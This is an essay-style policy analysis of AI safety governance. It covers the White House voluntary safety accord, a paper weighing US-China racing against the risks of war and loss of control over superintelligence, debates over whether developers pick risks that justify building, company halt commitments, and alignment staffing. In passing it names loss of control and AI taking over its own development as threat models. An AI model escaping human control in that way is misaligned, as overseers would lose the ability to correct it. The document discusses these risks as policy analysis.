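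The White House has taken a similar course. Its September accord with AI companies includes independent audits and protections against AI getting into systems by accident, and Trump also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Days later, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had turned down cooperation with China despite progress at his summit with Xi. The White House had still taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded.

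Kahn replies to Sacks that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labeling data and identifying AI-generated content. This answer is limited because those rules don't slow the development of frontier models. Amodei gives a better reply on concentrated power. He says AI tends to concentrate economic power anyway because training and running it takes so much computing power, and that open models only partly solve this because they need computing power too.

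This position depends most on the premise that companies can police themselves well enough for the models they will build over the next few years. The Hugging Face attack is evidence against it. Mowshowitz thinks that sincere disagreements about AI policy usually come down to how fast people expect AI to improve. In his account, opponents of the July statement want progress that is very fast by historical standards, while most signatories would accept that speed and fear something far faster. Companies have time to correct their mistakes if the opponents' forecast is right, but voluntary audits are unlikely to keep up if AI takes over its own development within a year or two.

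### The "Triple Risk" argument

Rendall and two colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the White House. Two of the three also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, but the newer paper is organized around three dangers for states: losing the race, starting a war, and losing control of superintelligence.

All three look worse if both countries race. At most one can win, and it might not be the United States. Racing would speed up the automation of weapons and perhaps of decisions to launch nuclear missiles. It would also make war by miscalculation more likely. AI capabilities are much harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so both sides could expect to win. Racing would also take time and money from alignment research. The paper therefore recommends that the United States put safety research first, alone and with others, bring Chinese experts into international safety forums, and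 avoid provoking China into a race.

This conclusion depends heavily on the choice of risks. The three don't include misuse by individuals, job losses, or the harm from delaying new medicines. Adding misuse would probably strengthen the case against racing, because a race also gives attackers dangerous models sooner, while adding the harm from delay would weaken that case.

A supporter of racing would count the first danger, defeat, as a reason to race, since a country that holds back is more likely to fall behind. Rendall and colleagues answer that China doesn't appear to be racing to superintelligence, at least in public. They don't yet see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. If China is racing in secret, the advice not to provoke it comes too late, and American restraint could make defeat more likely. The case against racing would then have to rest on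 the dangers of war and loss of control.

### Do developers choose the risks that let them keep building?

Rendall and colleagues suspect that some people are deliberately exaggerating the threat from China, and they note that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. Critics make a similar charge about developers' arguments for safety. A company can justify continuing to build whether it sees the main danger as a careless developer, which calls for a careful one, or a Chinese lead, which calls for an American one.

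Some versions of the charge are easy to answer. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, lists three: that companies talk about extinction to advertise their products, to distract people from present harms, or to get rules that shut out competitors. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. He adds that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Amodei, for example, was working on AI's risks by 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. Kahn reported that Amodei answered critics on the third version by saying Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow the frontier companies and favor smaller ones.

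This is good evidence that the companies didn't invent the danger, but it doesn't show that building is the right response, since Häggström shares the fear and wants the companies to stop building.

Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, argues that the fallback plan Alexander wants to preserve amounts to the same thing as the openly nationalist plan for American dominance. Under the fallback plan, careful companies race to widen their lead, pause near the dangerous point to make their AI safe, and release it just before careless rivals catch up. In both plans, the builders consider themselves the good guys and conclude that they must be first. Buterin would prefer a rule that makes the world better when everyone follows it, and this one does not. OpenAI's founders reasoned this way about Google, and Anthropic's founders later did so about OpenAI.

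In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Pace (2026) quotes Alexander's reply that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. Wanting a pause differs meaningfully from wanting to dominate. But a company can't wait for efforts to arrange a pause to fail before it starts building a lead, so in practice it has to race while it asks for one.

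One way to test a developer's sincerity is to look at whether it says in advance what would make it stop, and at what it does when that happens. In an August letter that Mowshowitz reproduces, Senator Bernie Sanders reminded three companies of their promises. Meta had said it would stop development if a model reached a critical level of risk that the company couldn't reduce. OpenAI had said it would "halt further development" at its own critical threshold until strong safeguards were in place. When Astra reached that threshold, OpenAI did restrict work on it, but the company itself decided when the safeguards were strong enough. Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop if safe AI proved impossible would be more convincing if he said what evidence would persuade him.

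Staffing is another way to check a developer's priorities. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation estimated in August that about 20 of the more than 1,000 people at OpenAI were working on how to align and control AI that improves itself. He said hiring couldn't add enough people quickly enough, so the company's leaders would have to move researchers from other work.
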